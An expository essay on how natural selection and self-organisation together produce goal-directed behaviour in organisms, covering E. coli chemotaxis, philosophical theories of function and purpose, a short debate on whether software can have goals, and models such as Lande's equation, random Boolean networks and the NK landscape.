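# How natural selection and self-organisation together shape the goals of evolved agents

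## What selection, self-organisation and goals mean

Bacteria swim towards food, cheetahs hunt, and birds defend their nests. Biologists need to explain how such goal-directed behaviour arises from natural selection, which has no foresight, and chemistry, which has no purposes. Most of the explanation involves two processes, natural selection and self-organisation. Natural selection is change in a population because heritable variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce. Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions among a system's parts, without an outside plan or selection among whole systems at the time. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that selection may not be the only source of order in organisms, and he called for a theory of "the marriage of selection and self-organization" (quoted in Kesić 2026, *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology*).

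### Natural selection and fitness

Short statements of natural selection go back to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and perhaps the most commonly cited one today is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
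- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in whatever makes the difference.

In 1970 Lewontin worded the heredity condition more strictly, as a correlation between parents' fitness and their offspring's fitness. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that this is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average, even if height has no effect on reproduction from then on.

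The conditions are very general. Inheritance can work through genes or culture. Resources need not be scarce, since two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster. Even organisms are not required. Lewontin cited test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors produced new variants, and those that were copied faster took over the mixture. One mutant and the original type both doubled every minute, but when the experimenters added a chemical that inhibits copying, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1.

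The mutant had an advantage only where the inhibitor was present, so fitness has to mean a variant's expected reproductive success in a given environment. The definition uses expected success because actual success also depends on luck. For example, lightning can kill a tree that was as fit as its neighbours.

Measuring fitness is harder than defining it. Textbooks often count offspring per individual, and Godfrey-Smith gives a case in which the count misleads. Type A splits in two after one day and type B splits in two after two days, so every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring. Population biologists instead find a growth rate λ for each type by solving

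1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. For type A the equation becomes 1 = 2/λ, so λ is 2 per day. For type B it becomes 1 = 2/λ², so λ is √2, or about 1.41. Starting from one individual of each, there will be 1,024 of type A after ten days and 32 of type B.

### Self-organisation, attractors and landscapes

The standard physical example of self-organisation is convection in a layer of fluid between two plates, with the lower plate heated. While the temperature difference between the plates is small, heat moves upwards through disorderly molecular motion. Above a critical difference, the fluid starts to circulate in regular cells, with warm fluid rising in some places and cooler fluid sinking beside it. No one designed this pattern, and selection cannot explain it, because layers of fluid do not reproduce and so do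 not meet Lewontin's conditions. The pattern arises from each parcel of fluid pushing on its neighbours, and it lasts only while heat flows.

If someone stirs the fluid and then leaves it alone, the cells form again. Mathematicians describe this using attractors. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule for how that state changes, and an attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system settles into from many starting points.

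An energy landscape represents attractors as valleys in a surface. Each point on the surface is a possible state of the system, with similar states close together and height representing energy. The system moves downhill, like a marble, until it comes to rest at the bottom of a valley. If there are several valleys, the starting point determines which one it reaches, and this may not be the deepest. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) bases its account of behaviour on this picture, with interactions among the system's parts shaping the surface. The picture does not fit attractors that are cycles, such as a heartbeat, because a system that repeats the same states forever cannot always be moving downhill.

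Biologists also use fitness landscapes, which are easy to confuse with this kind of landscape. A fitness landscape assigns a height to every possible genotype, and a population climbs it over generations as fitter variants spread. An individual organism moves on the first kind of landscape throughout its life, but it doesn't move on a fitness landscape because its genotype stays more or less the same.

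The genotype-phenotype map connects selection and self-organisation. It is the developmental process that turns inherited information into a body and its behaviour. Genes specify proteins, proteins react with each other, cells signal to other cells, and together these interactions produce a working animal. Mutation changes the input to this process, and selection acts on the output. The process itself is largely self-organised, so the internal dynamics of development determine which changes in behaviour a mutation can produce. Some mutations have large effects, but many make no important difference.

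### What counts as a goal

Under the working definition, a system is goal-directed towards an end state if it returns to its course after a disturbance and reaches that end state from varied starting points. The biologist Daniel McShea calls these marks persistence and plasticity, and Bourrat and Barron (2026) relate their own account to them in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. Philosophers have proposed stricter definitions, but this one lets an experimenter pick an end state, vary the starting conditions, interfere, and count how often the system still gets there, without settling anything about consciousness.

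Systems can pass the test to different degrees. A marble in a bowl passes it weakly, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, but a small wall in its path stops it. Watson treats getting round such obstacles as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour, because the system has to move away from its goal for a while to reach it.

When people say that an animal "wants" something, they may mean the effect that selection favoured in its ancestors or the end state towards which its mechanisms steer, or they may just be offering a description that helps an observer predict what the animal will do. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. Bourrat and Barron note that catching prey and producing offspring are equally legitimate candidates for a cheetah's goal, although the two operate on very different timescales. Selection favoured cheetahs that left more cubs. During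 a chase, however, the cheetah's brain and muscles steer it towards a moving gazelle, and nothing in that process needs to represent cubs.

An observer's description of something's purpose can be useful even when no goal-directed system is present. "The heart is for pumping blood" summarises a long physiological explanation, and few people take it to mean that the heart has goals. Such descriptions can also be wrong. Bourrat and Barron give the example of worker honeybees, which people once believed existed to serve the queen. Researchers later found that the workers collectively control her.

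An evolved agent's mechanisms can steer towards something other than what selection favoured, because selection acts only on results. Any internal arrangement that produced enough offspring in past environments would have survived selection. Watson observes that there are many ways to survive and reproduce, and that they do not all have the same parts organised in the same way. The selection history therefore does not fix the mechanism (this is called under-determination), and two arrangements that did equally well in the past may behave differently in conditions new to both.

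### How *E. coli* finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is simple enough for biologists to trace both processes in detail. It is too small to compare the concentration of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a chapter of an online course from the California Institute of Technology, describes how the cell swims in a fairly straight "run" for about a second, flails about in a "tumble" for about a tenth of a second, and then sets off in a new direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises during a run, the cell tumbles less often. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the source even though each new direction is random. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

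A short chain of proteins controls the tumbling. Receptors in the cell's membrane switch between an active and an inactive form. Active receptors cause an enzyme, CheA, to attach phosphate to a messenger protein, CheY, which then binds to the cell's motors and sets off a tumble. An attractant binding to a receptor makes the active form less likely, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell keeps swimming.

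This chain alone would guide the cell poorly. In a rich broth, the attractant would inactivate nearly all the receptors, and the cell would keep swimming whether conditions were improving or worsening. A slower process corrects for the background concentration. The enzyme CheR makes the receptors more active by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. After a jump in attractant, receptor activity falls, CheB removes fewer tags, the tags build up, and activity rises again over some minutes. Adaptation is "exact" if activity returns fully to its earlier level. Biocircuits reports that the steady tumbling frequency stays the same across more than five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration.

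It is not obvious why the correction should be exactly the right size. Earlier models achieved it by giving each reaction rate a carefully chosen value. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that the wiring could do the job, given two assumptions. CheR always works at full speed, so tags go on at a constant rate V_R. CheB acts only on active receptors, so the rate at which tags come off depends on the activity A and on nothing else about the receptors. In the simplest version of their model, the number of tagged receptors M then changes according to

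dM/dt = V_R − V_B · A / (K + A),

where V_B is CheB's top speed and K is the activity at which it runs at half that speed. M stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at

A* = K · V_R / (V_B − V_R),

provided V_B is larger than V_R. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula. If activity is above A*, tags come off faster than they go on and activity falls; if it is below, the tags accumulate and activity rises. Suppose V_B is 3 and V_R is 1, in any units. Activity settles at K/2, however much attractant is about. If the cell now makes half as much CheR again, activity settles at K. The cell tumbles more than it did, but it still returns exactly to its own resting level after every change. Engineers use the same arrangement, and Yi, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, identified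 it by their name for it. "Integral" refers to the tags, which add up past departures from the resting level and stop changing only when the departure is zero.

Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller model thousands of times with altered reaction rates and protein amounts. When they randomly raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, over 80 per cent of the resulting systems still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation, though adaptation time varied widely. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested the idea in living cells by changing the amounts of the proteins. Biocircuits reproduces their measurements for CheR, which run from about 0.4 to 5.7 times the normal amount. As CheR increased over that range, the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to 1, and the steady tumbling frequency rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second, but precision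 stayed within about 20 per cent of perfect. Cells with no CheR did not adapt.

Later measurements suggest that "exact" adaptation is an idealisation. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation becomes less precise as attractant concentrations rise. In the single-cell measurements in *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, precision averages 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and differs widely between cells. Changing the receptor harms adaptation more than changing protein amounts does. In *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, every receptor with an altered tagging site adapted less precisely. Adaptation is therefore robust to some changes but not others.

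The bacterium passes the test of goal-directedness at two levels. The circuit returns to its resting activity after a disturbance, across a wide range of backgrounds. The swimming cell tends to drift up a gradient whatever its starting position and heading, even when the water jostles it at random. But neither end state is food. Experimenters often attract the cell with methyl-aspartate, a close relative of the amino acid aspartate, because the cell cannot digest it. Selection presumably favoured finding nutrients, but the mechanism steers the cell towards whatever binds the receptor. An observer who says that the bacterium "wants food" will therefore predict its movements well unless the attractant is something it cannot digest, such as methyl-aspartate.

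In this example, selection explains why aspartate and serine attract *E. coli*, since ancestors that swam towards those amino acids did better. This is an inference from how useful amino acids are to the cell, and Alon and colleagues' experiment did not test it. The equation does not single out aspartate, and the same circuit would lead a cell up a gradient of poison just as reliably if the poison quieted the receptors. Self-organisation explains the precision of adaptation, which follows from the wiring in each cell for a wide range of protein amounts, so selection did not have to tune every reaction rate.

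The division is not strict, since selection may have favoured the wiring because it is robust. Løvdok, Bentele and colleagues (2009), in *Role of Translational Coupling in Robustness of Bacterial Chemotaxis Pathway*, suggest that selection for an output that stays steady despite random variation in protein amounts may explain how *E. coli*'s chemotaxis genes are organised. Barkai and Leibler argue that robustness also gives a population more room to evolve, because a robust circuit can absorb many mutations without losing its key property. More than one robust circuit was available to selection. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* compares *E. coli* with the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, whose circuit has two additional feedback loops. The model of that circuit also adapts robustly, and it predicts that, unlike in *E. coli*, the resting level of phosphate-carrying CheY will hold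 steady when the amounts of CheR and CheB change.

Chemotaxis is an easy case because it involves only a handful of proteins and a memory that lasts minutes. Most organisms develop from an egg or a seed, and many have brains that reorganise themselves throughout life, so it is much harder to say how selection and self-organisation combine to produce their goals. It is also unclear whether evolved software is the same kind of case. Lewontin's conditions don't require any particular material, and a genetic algorithm, a program that scores candidate solutions and breeds from the better ones, appears to meet them. But it may lack anything like a cell's chemistry or an embryo's development between the inherited code and the behaviour. The remaining question is what limits evolutionary search, in nature or on a computer, when there are far more possible genotypes than any population could try.

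## Philosophical arguments about where organisms' goals come from

Most biologists would say that *E. coli* swims in order to find food, even though the cell also swims towards methyl-aspartate, which it cannot digest. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. One answer is that ancestors which found food this way left more descendants. Another is that a cell has to keep rebuilding itself, and food supplies the materials. Some theorists think a full explanation needs both selection and self-organisation, while sceptics suspect that observers read the purpose into the cell.

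### Purpose from a history of selection

In the mid-twentieth century, biologists wanted to talk about purposes without implying that evolution has a plan or that future events cause present ones. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) traces the word they used, "teleonomy", to Colin Pittendrigh in 1958, and describes the version the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later defended. For Mayr, a process is teleonomic if it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there. For example, a salmon's homing ends at the stream where it hatched. The program, which Mayr thought of mainly as instructions in DNA, exists before the salmon sets off, so no future event has to cause the journey.

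The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed a related theory, the selected-effect theory of function. It defines a trait's function as the effect for which selection favoured it in the past. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. The theory also explains how a trait can fail at its function. A diseased heart may hardly pump, but pumping is still its function because a trait's function depends on what earlier versions of it did. This result is hard to derive from a description of what the organ does now.

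Having a function is different from having a goal. As Okasha notes, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not a process or an activity. A behaviour's function can also differ from its goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that experiments with artificial lights would show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Okasha thinks selection probably favoured the movement for an advantage that goes along with light level, such as avoiding predators. Under the selected-effect theory, predator avoidance would then be the movement's function, even though the mechanism steers by light.

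The selected-effect theory has difficulty with newly arisen traits. Suppose a mutation gives a bacterium an enzyme that destroys a new antibiotic. The enzyme saves the cell's life, but no ancestor had it, so under the theory it has no function. It gains one some generations later, once selection has spread it through the population, although its chemistry is the same. Defenders of the theory usually accept this, on the grounds that the enzyme's initial benefit was accidental. This is a minor problem if the aim is to explain why a trait is common, but it is less satisfying if the aim is to describe what the enzyme does for the cell when it first appears.

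Okasha calls Mayr's genetic program a metaphor at best, because the genome reacts to its surroundings and gene activity often depends on outside triggers. A stored set of instructions would not depend so heavily on the rest of the cell.

### Purpose from self-production

In 1790 Immanuel Kant described an organism as something whose parts produce and sustain one another, unlike the parts of a watch, which a watchmaker has to supply. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production "autopoiesis", and Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio later built a general theory of biological autonomy on similar ideas.

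*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) explains the idea using a single cell. Metabolism makes proteins, nucleic acids and lipids, which fold and assemble correctly only in a suitable internal environment. The cell maintains that environment by using transport proteins to control what crosses its membrane, and metabolism makes the components of both the proteins and the membrane. Theorists in this tradition describe the loop in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a physical process, as an enzyme channels a reaction. A system has "organisational closure" if every constraint in it helps to produce at least one other and depends on at least one other for its existence. The closure applies only to constraints, and the cell still needs a steady supply of matter and energy from outside.

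On this account, the cell has goals because it will fall apart if it stops working. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever an observer thinks. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) say the most basic norm is to do what keeps the organism alive. The new antibiotic-destroying enzyme is not a problem for this account, because it helps maintain the cell from the moment it appears.

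One objection is that flames and hurricanes also keep themselves going. A candle flame's heat vaporises wax, and the burning vapour supplies more heat. The selected-effect theory excludes flames because they have no heritable variation for selection to act on. One flame can light another, but the new flame's size and colour depend on its own fuel and air supply. Jaeger instead argues that organisms, unlike flames and hurricanes, use the energy flowing through them to build the constraints that keep the flow going. A candle flame, for example, does not make its own wick. The difference is real but may be one of degree, since a hurricane's circulation helps to channel the air that sustains it.

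A sterile worker ant's behaviour is harder to explain if an organism's most basic goal is to stay alive. She maintains her own body, but much of her work goes into raising the queen's brood, and she may die defending the nest. Jaeger replies that inclusive fitness, which takes account of relatives' reproduction as well as an individual's own, explains most cases of self-sacrifice. But inclusive fitness is part of the theory of natural selection. Genes for tending the brood spread because the worker's relatives carry copies of them. Selected-effect theorists can use this explanation directly, while defenders of the organisational account must either borrow it or treat the whole colony as the thing that maintains itself.

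### How selection and self-organisation might combine

In their 1995 book *Darwinism Evolving*, David Depew and Bruce Weber listed seven possible relations between natural selection and self-organisation. They changed the list slightly in a later article. Batten, Salthe and Boschetti, in *Visions of Evolution*, go through the original list and give examples of each relation:

- The two are unrelated. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, for instance, credit selection alone with producing new levels of biological organisation.
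- Self-organisation is an auxiliary to selection, much like genetic drift (random change in how common variants are). Biologists look for selection first and consider other causes if that fails.
- Self-organisation constrains selection, which drives evolution. Kauffman argued that large gene networks have spontaneous order that selection can alter only to a limited extent.
- Selection constrains self-organisation, which drives evolution. In Daniel Brooks and E. O. Wiley's theory, new species arise spontaneously, and selection prunes them.
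- Selection "instantiates" self-organisation. Rod Swenson treats natural selection as a special case of a physical tendency towards states that produce entropy as fast as possible.
- Selection generates self-organisation. William Wimsatt argues that selection favours developmental programs that stabilise themselves.
- The two are aspects of a single process. Kauffman also suggested that selection keeps living systems near the boundary between order and chaos, where they can evolve most readily.

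Batten and colleagues think that the relation between natural selection and self-organisation may differ between systems, or between stages of the same system. They summarise their view as "self-organization proposes what natural selection disposes". The best argument for this is that selection cannot favour a variant that has not yet appeared, so something else has to explain which variants appear. One of their examples is the Baldwin effect, in which animals discover a useful behaviour by exploring or imitating, and selection then favours genetic changes that support it.

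They also give selection too small a role. They claim that biologists have demonstrated in nature only balancing selection, which preserves variation, and stabilising selection, which holds a population near its current average. But antibiotics have repeatedly shifted populations of bacteria towards resistance.

Johnson and Lam (2010), in *Self-organization, Natural Selection, and Evolution*, reject the idea that self-organisation and selection compete. They agree that organisms rely heavily on the pattern-forming processes of physics, so selection does not have to build every mechanism from scratch, and that these processes strongly constrain what can evolve. But self-organising processes are sensitive to their surroundings. A hurricane weakens over cold water, whereas a developing embryo often has to produce the same pattern in warm and cold weather. Selection therefore has to capture and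 control these processes, and Johnson and Lam conclude that it remains the creative force in evolution.

*The uniqueness of biological self-organization* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that if the self-organising properties of living matter fix the basic forms of life, then physical law, rather than selection, would determine the main pathways of evolution. This argument holds only if evolution had few other forms available, and showing that a form can arise by self-organisation does not establish that.

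Saying that self-organisation "proposes" and selection "disposes" describes a single round of evolution fairly well. Over many rounds, the variants that selection keeps become the starting point for later variants, so past selection affects what self-organisation can produce. For example, selection probably helped to preserve the wiring of *E. coli*'s chemotaxis circuit, and new mutations now act on a cell that already has it. This favours Johnson and Lam's position, though calling either process *the* creative one adds little once it is clear what each contributes.

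The combined view handles the hard cases well. Chemistry explains what the new enzyme does when it first appears, and selection explains why it later becomes common. A flame organises itself but has no history of selection, so it has no purpose. For ants, selection explains why a sterile worker raises a brood that is not her own, while interactions among ants explain much of how a colony behaves. Batten and colleagues describe species of army ants in which developing larvae and newly emerged workers agitate the adults by touch and chemical signals, which helps start the colony's nomadic phase. We could not infer that mechanism from the selection history alone because, as Watson argued, many different internal organisations could have passed the same selection.

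The combined view risks becoming too easy to accept. Batten and colleagues suspect that the "single process" version is gaining support partly because it amounts to little more than the claim that both processes are involved. To be more than a compromise, the view has to predict which variants a particular developmental system will produce and how selection will then change that system.

### Which entities could have goals?

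Bourrat and Barron ask which systems are candidates for having goals, leaving aside whether any system really has them. Their test is to imagine moving an entity to a random place elsewhere in its biologically normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and multiply there. If it can do so only in a particular position within a larger system, any goal probably belongs to that larger system.

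| Entity | Does it pass? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human gene | No | Copying needs a special starting sequence, which an isolated gene lacks |
| Human chromosome | Only within the nucleus | It carries such sequences but needs the nucleus's copying machinery |
| Retrotransposon (DNA that can copy itself to new places in the genome) | Yes, if the right enzymes are present | Some encode these enzymes themselves, while others rely on enzymes from other retrotransposons |
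| Cell | Often | Many types grow in a dish, but a long motor neuron soon dies |
| Tissue or organ | Usually not | A skin graft needs a blood supply, and an organ needs careful reconnection |
| Whole organism | Usually | It needs resources but no exact position |
| Insect colony | Often | Beekeepers routinely move whole hives |

Under Bourrat and Barron's test, the colony is a better candidate than a sterile worker, though they do not discuss the worker separately. She might survive alone for a while but would leave no offspring. The heart fails the test even though its function is clear.

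Bourrat and Barron admit that choosing the test's "normal" environment is partly arbitrary, and the retrotransposon example shows how much the result can depend on that choice. They also restrict the test to biological systems. Without that restriction, a forest fire might pass, since a fire moved to another dry forest would keep burning and could start new fires. The test therefore helps to decide which part of the living world a goal might belong to, but it does not explain why living things have goals and fires don't.

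Bourrat and Barron also warn that although talk of goals can suggest hypotheses, it leaves out details that may matter and may lead people to take a metaphor literally. In the 1960s V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed a form of group selection that rested on claims that animals behave for the good of their group or species. Critics replied that such explanations ignored how selection acted on individuals. The biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett have accused biologists of "teleophobia", an irrational fear of goal language. Bourrat and Barron partly agree, but think that "teleophilia", or seeing goals everywhere, does at least as much harm.

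### Sceptics of biological agency

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites *Biological agency: A concept without a research program* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025) for the objection that "agency" is often an intuitive label for behaviour that researchers do not yet understand, and that experiments cannot show the label to be wrong. This is a serious problem for general claims that cells or tissues are agents. It has less force against a claim that names an end state and predicts how the system will respond to a particular disturbance.

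Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may have little in common except that people see them as goal-directed. A tadpole turns into a frog, an injured salamander regrows a limb, and a salmon returns to the stream where it hatched, but these processes have quite different explanations. Psychologists have found that people see purposes from an early age, even where there are none. Appearances can mislead scientists too. *Portia* spiders seem to plan their routes when they take long detours to reach prey, losing sight of it on the way, but experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of vision.

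Okasha is also unconvinced by definitions based on behaviour alone, including those built on persistence and plasticity. He argues that it is hard to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl from these definitions, and that the same behaviour is usually compatible with several different goals. The definitions are also hard to apply when the goal no longer exists. If a salmon heads for a stream that has dried up, it is unclear in what sense it is on course for anything. Okasha prefers a definition based on an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour. This would help with the salmon, but it is much less clear that a developing tadpole contains a representation of a frog.

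The working definition used so far avoids some of these problems because an experimenter chooses the end state in advance, but the things that fit the definition may not all belong to one natural category.

Okasha is more favourable to evolutionary biologists who treat a whole organism *as if* it were pursuing fitness. He argues that this works only when the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved to serve the same overall end. Some organisms lack it. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain variant of the X chromosome produce no sperm carrying a Y chromosome. They make far fewer viable sperm, but the variant benefits because the surviving sperm carry it. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs to get into a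 sheep to complete its life cycle. The climb makes no sense as behaviour that serves the ant, because it evolved through selection on the fluke.

### Can software have goals of its own?

Jaeger uses the organisational account to argue that software cannot have its own goals. Organisms produce and maintain themselves, so the goal of staying alive comes from their own organisation. A program works towards objectives that people gave it, on hardware that people built. Even a program that chooses among many tasks without supervision does so for somebody else. Unlike a cell, which must keep working to exist, a program also has no stake in continuing, because a user can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it runs.

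Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate self-production, and researchers have simulated it since John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing automata. But he thinks such a simulation would almost certainly not be alive or capture everything an organism can do. In a cell, the machinery that reads the genes is itself made by reading them. A computer keeps software and hardware as separate as possible, and its programs do not build the processors that run them. Adding a robot body would not change this, because people would still have to supply the sensors and motors.

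A functionalist would reject the starting point, because functionalists hold that a state counts as a goal because of its causal role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of or where the state came from. The philosopher Ernest Nagel took a similar approach to goal-directedness, which Okasha notes was meant to cover people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems. If a program contains a state that represents an outcome, and that state steers its behaviour towards the outcome despite varied obstacles, then a functionalist can say that the program has a goal. On this view, it doesn't matter that a person installed the goal, just as it doesn't matter that bacteria did not choose to be attracted to aspartate.

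Jaeger can answer that the bacterium needs nutrients to keep itself in existence, and that nothing comparable makes a program's objective matter to the program. This difference is real, but the point about storage is weaker than it looks, because laboratories freeze bacteria for years and revive them, and nobody concludes that bacteria have no goals. The thawed cell differs from the program in that it has to start rebuilding itself again. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a goal has to serve the system's upkeep to count as the system's own. López-Díaz and Gershenson are sympathetic to the organisational tradition, but they do not think that internally grounded purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine.

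Jaeger also concludes that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely within current approaches, because his definition of general intelligence includes setting one's own goals. This does not establish how capable a program could become at pursuing goals that people gave it. A program may steer reliably towards an outcome whether or not the outcome matters to it, and may generalise in ways its designers did not intend.

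## Mathematical models of how development steers selection

If self-organisation produces the variants and selection keeps some of them, a model should predict which variants will arise and how much that affects the outcome of selection. Several mathematical models are designed to do this. Some apply the same selection to organisms with different internal organisation, and others remove selection to show what order remains.

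### Lande's equation

Animal breeders have long used an equation that predicts how much one trait will change under selection. In 1979 the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended it to several traits at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ is the response to selection, the change in each trait's average over one generation. β is the selection gradient, the slope of relative fitness against each trait when the other traits are held constant. G is a matrix of heritable variation. Its diagonal entries are variances, which measure how much each trait varies for reasons that offspring predictably inherit. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much each pair of traits varies together.

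Suppose the traits are the lengths of an animal's front and hind legs. Many of the same genes affect both pairs, so animals that inherit long front legs usually inherit long hind legs too. Let both variances be 1 and the covariance be 0.9. If selection favours longer front and hind legs, β is (1, 1), and the front legs change by 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If selection favours longer front legs and shorter hind legs, β is (1, −1), and the front legs change by only 1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1.

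| Selection gradient (front, hind) | Response (front, hind) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.9, 1.9) |
| (1, −1) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |

Selection on each trait is equally strong in the top two rows, but the response is 19 times smaller in the second row. In the bottom row, the hind legs lengthen almost as much as the front legs even though their length has no effect on fitness, so an evolved change need not have been useful.

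A covariance of 0.9 slows the change in proportions but does not prevent it. If selection continued and G stayed the same, the population would eventually reach the favoured proportions. Only a covariance of exactly 1 would make that impossible. Lande's equation also takes G as given. Biologists estimate G by comparing relatives, and the estimate does not explain why development links the two traits. The equation does not predict whether a completely new form will appear, either.

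### Random Boolean networks

In 1969 Kauffman studied model gene networks with no history of selection. Each of N genes is either on or off. Each gene takes inputs from K genes picked at random, and a randomly chosen rule determines from those inputs whether it will be on at the next step. All the genes update together. Since the network has a finite number of states and fixed rules, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle, called an attractor.

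The simplest interesting network has two genes that copy each other's state. If both are on, they stay on, and if both are off, they stay off. If only one is on, they swap states at every step. The network therefore has three attractors.

Large networks with many inputs per gene can pass through an enormous number of states before repeating. But Kauffman found that in networks with two inputs per gene, most genes soon become permanently on or off, and the cycles are short. He proposed that attractors correspond to cell types, since a liver cell and a nerve cell have the same genes in different states of activity. In his simulations the number of attractors grew roughly as the square root of N. For 100,000 genes, once a common estimate for humans, that gives about 316, close to the roughly 250 cell types biologists had counted.

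The match did not last. The simulations had covered only a small sample of starting states, so they missed attractors that few states lead to. In 2003 Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved that the average number of attractors in these networks grows faster than any power of N. Geneticists also cut their estimate of the number of human protein-coding genes to about 20,000. In 2005 Konstantin Klemm and Stefan Bornholdt showed that most of the attractors exist only because every gene updates at exactly the same moment. In the two-gene network, for example, the swapping ends as soon as one gene updates slightly early, because both genes are then in the same state. Klemm and Bornholdt found that the number of attractors that survive small timing differences grows more slowly than the number of genes.

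Kauffman's numerical argument about cell types therefore fails, but he was right about the more basic point that randomly wired networks with few inputs per gene can have stable patterns of activity without selection for them. Real gene networks are not wired at random, so this result doesn't show how real cell types arose. It does mean that stability alone is weak evidence of past selection for stability.

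### The NK model

In the late 1980s Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model to study what selection can achieve when genes interact. A genotype has N genes, each with two versions, and its fitness is the average of the genes' contributions. Each contribution depends on the gene's own version and the versions of K other genes, with a random number between 0 and 1 drawn for every combination.

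With K = 0, one version of each gene is better regardless of the other genes. A population can improve one gene at a time until it reaches the only peak in the fitness landscape. That peak's average height is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

As K increases, changing one gene alters the contributions of more of the other genes, so a mutation that improves one contribution often lowers others. At the maximum, K = N − 1, every mutation redraws every contribution at random. Neighbouring genotypes then have unrelated fitnesses, and the chance that a genotype is a peak, meaning it is fitter than all N of its neighbours, is 1/(N + 1). The landscape therefore has 2ᴺ/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 10²⁸ for 100 genes.

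Most of these peaks are mediocre. Fitness is an average of 100 random numbers, so nearly all genotypes score close to 0.5. A peak is the best of only 101 such genotypes, so it typically scores about 0.57, while the best genotype in the whole landscape scores about 0.8. A population that accepts only improvements, one mutation at a time, will almost certainly stop at a mediocre peak. With more genes, the typical peak scores even closer to 0.5.

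Interactions can sometimes help. In Kauffman's simulations, populations with K = 2 reached slightly higher fitness than those with K = 0. Real populations can also escape from some peaks through processes such as recombination or, in small populations, chance genetic changes. Real interactions are also less arbitrary than the model's random numbers, so the high-K landscape is best seen as a worst case.

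Past selection is also harder to infer from organisms stuck near a local fitness peak. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) notes that when gene interactions are common, the genomes of these organisms may contain very little information about the environment that selected them.

### Simplicity bias

The NK model assigns fitness directly to genotypes and leaves out development. Researchers use another group of models, which includes development, to study how often random mutations produce each form.

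The genetic code is a small example. A single-letter change to ATG, the DNA triplet for the amino acid methionine, can produce isoleucine in three ways, leucine in two and valine in only one. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* distinguishes this asymmetry from mutation bias in the narrow sense, which arises when some DNA changes happen more often than others. Even if all the changes were equally common, isoleucine would still appear three times as often as valine.

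The differences can be much larger in RNA. RNA molecules fold as their letters pair with each other, and many sequences fold into the same shape. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape for sequences of 20 letters has about 10 orders of magnitude more sequences than the rarest. At 100 letters, the estimated difference is over 50 orders of magnitude.

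Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", branching figures that a computer program draws from nine whole-number genes, show why the common forms also tend to be simple. Dawkins used them in *The Blind Watchmaker* to illustrate the power of selection. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, analysed all 46 million genotypes within a limited range of gene values. The ninth gene sets the number of rounds of drawing. If it is 1, the program draws a single vertical line whose length depends on one other gene. The remaining seven genes can each take any of seven values without changing the picture, so at least 823,543 genotypes produce the same line. An elaborate figure depends on more of the genes, so far fewer genotypes produce it.

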